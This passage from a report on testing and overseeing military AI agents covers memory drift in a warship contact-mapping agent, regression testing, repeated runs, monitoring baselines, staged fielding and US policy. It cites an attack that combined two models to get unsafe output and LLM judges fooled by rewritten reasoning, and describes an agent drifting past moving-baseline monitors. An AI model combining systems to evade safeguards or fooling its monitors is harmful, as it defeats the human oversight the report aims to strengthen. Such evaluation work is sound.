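| Specifiability | The connected platforms and tools stay the same | The agent may gain tools or helper agents after the test |
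| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so an early variation spreads |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without any declared change |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| Composability | A part behaves in the whole system as it did alone | Agents send each other free text that no specification covers |
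| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it | The agent's behaviour is fast, opaque and changing |

In one of the study's examples, an agent proposes reassigning military units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another takes away the unit that screens the main attack force, an hour before the attack. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both in the class "reassign a unit", sample the harmless one and record a pass.

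Components that pass their own tests can still be unsafe when combined. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with two language models that each complied with less than 3% of malicious requests. An attacker who used the two together got unsafe output 43% of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attack rather than a command system, but it shows that a combined system's safety cannot be inferred from separate tests of its parts.

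Richard and colleagues write that when a system change damages an assurance case, it damages the argument, the step that connects test results to a claim about the fielded system. The results can be accurate and the claim clear, but the results may still give little reason to believe the claim.

### A worked scenario: the watch officer's picture

One of the study's five scenarios is set in a group of warships. An agent maintains a shared map of everything in the area by combining surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports. It decides which sensors to query to fill gaps. It also keeps its memory between watches, so the relieving officer starts with a current map.

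The agent's memory holds its inferences as well as its observations, and the map does not distinguish between them. Suppose that at 2 a.m. the radar picks up a slow vessel near a fishing ground, and the agent infers that it is a fishing boat. The officer who takes over at 4 a.m. sees "fishing boat" and cannot tell that no sensor ever identified it. Because the agent also directs the search, it may send the patrol aircraft to other contacts and leave its guess unchecked.

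Some invented figures show how test evidence can go out of date in this way. Suppose that labels based on direct observation are correct 98% of the time and inferred labels 80% of the time. Testers start the agent with an almost empty memory, and 10% of its labels are inferences:

0.90 × 98 + 0.10 × 80 = 96.2%

After a week at sea, 40% of the labels are inferences:

0.60 × 98 + 0.40 × 80 = 90.8%

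The error rate has more than doubled, from 3.8% to 9.2%. The software, its version number and the sensors have not changed since the test, so no rule requires a new test. Wiping the memory at each change of watch would restore the tested condition but would also remove the feature the officers wanted.

Testers can measure the effect of an agent's memory by giving it the same recorded hour of sensor data with an empty memory, a day-old memory and a week-old memory. They have to control what the agent receives, because an agent with a different memory may query different sensors. They can record every sensor's responses and supply them again during the replay, but the replay cannot continue faithfully if the agent makes a query that nobody recorded, such as a request for a sonar reading prompted by the week-old memory.

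The crew can reduce the problem by having the software store each label's source and time and mark the label as observed or inferred. Developers have to build this in from the start because nobody can reliably reconstruct a label's origin later. Richard and colleagues note that few deployed systems record it.

A mistake can be hard to correct once the agent has shared it. An officer may delete the mistaken label "fishing boat" from the map while the label remains in a summary that the agent has already sent to an allied ship. Testers could plant 50 wrong labels, have officers correct them, and count how many reappear within the next hour.

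### Narrower claims that testers can support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control". They derive ten narrower claims that testers might support if the methods mature, four of which matter most to an operator.

Testers can limit the claim to a stated role and setting. For the warships, the claim might cover only surface contacts in named waters, with listed sensors and a memory no more than 24 hours old. Makers of self-driving cars do the same when they specify the roads and weather a car is designed for. The approach is weaker in military use because an enemy will try to push the agent outside those limits.

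They can also judge both the agent's steps and its final answer. An agent may reach the right conclusion after querying the wrong database, but the same mistake will produce a wrong conclusion on another day. Reading thousands of these records takes people too long, so testers often use another language model as the judge. In one experiment cited by the study, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judge's false positives rose by up to 90%. This is one more reason to check such judges against human experts. According to the study, model judges are better suited to exploration than to certification.

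Software can enforce some rules while the agent runs. For example, a checking program can block any order to redirect an aircraft until an officer approves it. The program needs a precise rule, so it could not enforce an instruction like "respect the commander's intent."

The remaining claim concerns variation. Testers can measure how much the agent's behaviour differs between runs of the same task and report the range.

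The study is a preprint, and it did not test an actual military agent. The researchers inferred the eight weaknesses from what agents are like and what the methods require, and classified programmes may already have solved some of them. The researchers interviewed about a dozen experts, whom they found through personal connections. Many of the proposed methods also come from preprints, and nobody has tried them in a command post. The largest gap is human supervision, which the study names as an assumption but does not assess, partly because that requires experiments with people. Judging an operator's reliance also requires a measured baseline, which a changing agent may not have. The public promise that a person will oversee such agents therefore rests for now on that person being present.

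### Rerunning a fixed core of problems

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. A test office can keep a fixed core set of problems for each tool and run both the old and new versions on it before anyone installs the update.

The office should decide in advance how large a drop it will accept. Suppose the limit for the detector's score is two percentage points. On a core of 400 images, the old version gets 380 right. The new one fails on 12 of those but gets 8 right that the old one missed, for a total of 376. The score has dropped by one point, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of about three points to a gain of about one. The office could not approve the update, because a loss of more than two points remains plausible, even though a vendor could truthfully report "no significant difference". With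 2,000 images and the same proportions, the interval would run from almost no loss to a loss of just under two points, and the update would pass.

An average score should not be the only condition for accepting an update. The core problem set can include a few dozen problems, such as images of ambulances and hospitals, on which any new failure stops the update.

Developers can adapt to a fixed core as they can to any reused test, so each round also needs fresh problems. Running both versions on both sets separates real progress from familiarity:

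| | Fixed core | Fresh problems |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 78% |
| New version | 88% | 78% |

In this hypothetical example, the new version gains eight points only on the old problems. It has probably adapted to the core problems and will probably do no better than its predecessor in actual use.

### Repeated runs

An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so testers should run each task several times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. One run per problem is enough for a detector that always gives the same answer to the same image.

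Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs on a set of 100 tasks. Agent A always succeeds at 80 tasks and always fails at the other 20, while Agent B has an 80% chance of success at every task. A single run of each task would give both agents a score of about 80. If each task is run five times, A succeeds every time at 80 tasks, but B at only about 33 (0.8^5 is 0.33). Operators can learn which tasks to keep away from A, but they can never be sure that B will succeed at a given task, and it may give two staffs different plans for the same problem.

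Such variation can also hide the effect of a change. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of ten designs for coordinating several agents. In seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the difference between runs.

Testers must compare older and newer memories, as described for the warships, to see what happens as the memory grows. Repeated runs from the same starting memory do not show this.

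### Monitoring in use

Some changes occur only after deployment, so part of the testing has to continue then. The simplest monitor is a regular check by people. Suppose analysts closely examine 50 random clear-day alerts each week, and six or more false alerts trigger an investigation. While precision stays at 95%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 4% of weeks, or about twice a year. If precision falls to 85%, there will be an investigation in about 78% of weeks, so the cell will probably notice the drop within two weeks. The analysts should also search some random tiles that produced no alert, because checking alerts cannot reveal a rise in missed vehicles.

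Software can monitor an agent's behaviour continuously, for example by recording how often it queries each sensor and how many steps it takes. Whether it detects gradual changes depends on the baseline. Suppose a monitor compares each month with the previous one and gives a warning if the share of contacts checked by aircraft falls by more than two points. If the share falls by 1.5 points a month, it will be 18 points lower after a year without triggering a warning. A monitor that used the original test as its baseline would have given a warning in the second month. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend pairing any moving baseline with a fixed one.

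They also describe keeping a frozen copy of the system as it was when an authority approved it. Staff give the copy a sample of live inputs and compare its answers with those of the fielded system. A growing number of disagreements shows that the fielded system has changed from the version that passed the test. The fielded system may have learned something true about the area, so a person has to examine some of the disagreements to judge which version is right.

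### Staged fielding

In staged fielding, a few users receive a new version before everyone else, which limits the harm it can do before people notice a fault. Suppose that an update makes a serious mistake on one alert in 1,000, that each cell handles 100 alerts a day, and that people need a week after the first mistake to recognise the fault and restore the old version. During that week, the update will cause an average of 0.7 further mistakes if one cell has it and 14 if 20 cells do.

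Finding the mistake takes longer when only one cell uses the new version. That cell has about a 95% chance of encountering it within 30 days, while 20 cells would have the same chance within a day and a half. A unit can shorten the wait by running the new version silently beside the old one in many cells and comparing the outputs, while operators act only on the old version's alerts.

### Evidence with an expiry date and an owner

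No test settles the matter for good if the system keeps changing. Richard and colleagues therefore treat the decision to field an agent as one that an authority has to keep renewing. Each piece of evidence should have a condition on which it expires and a person responsible for it. For the two invented systems, the entries might be:

| Claim | Expires | Owner | Until renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of the detector's clear-day alerts are correct | After six months, or after a new version or sensor | The test office | Analysts check every alert |
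| At least 95% of the warships' contact labels are correct | When the memory is more than 24 hours old, or after a new data source | The officer responsible for the map | The map shows only observed labels |

The last column gives units a fallback when a test expires. Commanders would ignore a rule that made a unit switch off its detector in the middle of an operation, but they can more easily accept going back to checking every alert.

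The owner needs the authority to restrict the tool and the money to retest it, because an owner with neither can only record that the evidence is no longer valid.

Other industries have ways of avoiding a full retest after every small change. In the United States, medical device makers can agree in advance with the regulator on a limited range of modifications and how to check them. A test office could similarly let developers retrain the detector on new snow images, provided the retrained version passes the fixed core, but require a full trial with operators for a new kind of sensor. Richard and colleagues also suggest that a measured change in behaviour should reopen an approval even if nobody has altered the software, but they warn that nobody has yet established how large that change should be.

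### What US policy requires

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) directs CDAO to arrange with vendors for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". This is to be a primary criterion for buying models. The department's reasoning, given under the heading "Speed Wins", is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

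The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The paragraph creating the board lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". The board could waive rules that exist only in department policy, such as the requirement for independent test data in DoD Manual 5000.101, but not the operational testing that Congress requires by law for major programmes. The under secretary who oversees both CDAO and developmental testing policy sets up the board. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

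Monthly reports to senior officials must include deployment speed for the strategy's seven leading projects. CDAO must also measure usage and "mission impact", and future funding will depend mainly on those two. The strategy does not define mission impact, which could include how often a tool is wrong.

Five months later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) made assurance one of four pillars of national-security AI policy, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to test, evaluate, verify and validate them. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That standard is demanding for a detector trained without any images of snow, for example.

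The memorandum also addresses silent updates by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, testers will at least know when a vendor has replaced a model. The memorandum does not define "materially modify", and the clause offers little help with an agent whose memory changes during ordinary work.

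The same memorandum is also meant to speed up the adoption of AI. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* reports, the memorandum revoked certain Biden administration restrictions. Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. By the same date, the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, including methods for sustaining high-security systems. Publication is required only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see the methods. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

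Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the steering committee on evaluating AI. A Senate report on the fiscal 2025 bill prompted the October 2026 GAO report.

GAO examined CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which is meant to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. Only three of the division's 10 authorised posts were filled in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during the office's restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained unfinished. A council where the services discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department said closer cooperation could have eased difficulties they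 had in that period.

The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, two older GAO recommendations are still open, including one that the department set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. These findings matter for expiring evidence because someone has to be responsible for it, though they concern one small division and the services' own test organisations do most of the testing. KJZZ reports that, in the GAO survey that found officials unsure about monitoring after deployment, six of the 10 project teams had identified risks in operational use.

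### The case for speed

Delaying a new model also prolongs the old one's mistakes. Suppose that staff officers use a language model to find relevant reports, of which there are 1,000 a month. The model misses 10% of them, and its successor would miss 6%. For each month of further testing, the staff miss 40 more reports than they would with the newer model. The strategy makes this point in general terms by stating that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old".

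GAO, which has no stake in the strategy, also reports that adversaries are investing heavily in military AI. An enemy who changes tactics every few weeks can make a careful two-year evaluation useless before it ends.

Supporters of speed can also argue that the field is the best place to learn. The strategy calls for "putting AI capabilities in operators' hands" and collecting their feedback within days. Richard and colleagues, who are much more cautious about agents, agree that some evidence can come only from systems in service. If a unit can restore the previous version within hours, a bad update need not do much damage. The strategy supports this by requiring designs that let the department replace one component without rebuilding the rest.

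### The case for slower fielding

Field feedback covers only the errors that people notice, so nobody reports a vehicle that both the analysts and the detector missed. Some errors also come to light too late to prevent harm, and restoring an earlier version of the software could not have undone the Minab strike.

Frequent replacement can also leave too little time for testing. If a vendor releases a major model every four months and a proper trial with operators takes five, each trial will end after the unit has moved on to another model. Operators can also run out of time to learn where a new model fails before it is replaced.

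A slower start may lead to faster adoption. GAO argues that careful development lets troops adopt a tool quickly and with confidence. After one bad experience with an untested tool, a unit may ignore its better successor. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Three Democratic senators wrote in a letter of 21 September 2026 that they were concerned agencies had put adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

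### Matching the test to the task

Each case is sound for some tasks, and the reliance rule's reasoning helps to show which. In the example of the staff reports, two more months of testing led to 80 missed reports. Suppose a hidden fault in the new model would cause 400 extra misses before anyone noticed it. The extra testing is worthwhile only if it has more than a 20% chance (80/400) of finding such a fault. If the staff can restore the old model quickly, limiting the fault to 100 extra misses, the threshold rises to 80%, and they should probably install the new model at once. For a tool that ranks targets, a hidden fault might do as much harm as 8,000 missed reports, so the same delay would be justified if testing had more than a 1% chance of finding it.

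The 30-day rule makes no such distinction between tasks, but it does not say that a new model must take over every task on the same day. A test office could use the month as follows:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Run the fixed core and fresh problems on the old and new models |
| 4–10 | Repeat the agent tasks several times each, and test the connections to other software |
| 11–20 | Give the new model to one group for drafting and searching, with weekly checks |
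| 21–30 | Extend those uses if the checks are good, and run the model silently on higher-stakes tasks |

This timetable is feasible only if the problem sets already exist and the office has people to run them. MYSTIC DEPOT's shared testing software could shorten the work planned for the first ten days. On day 30, staff officers would be using the new model to search and summarise reports, but the target planners would still be using the old one while testers compared the two models' rankings.
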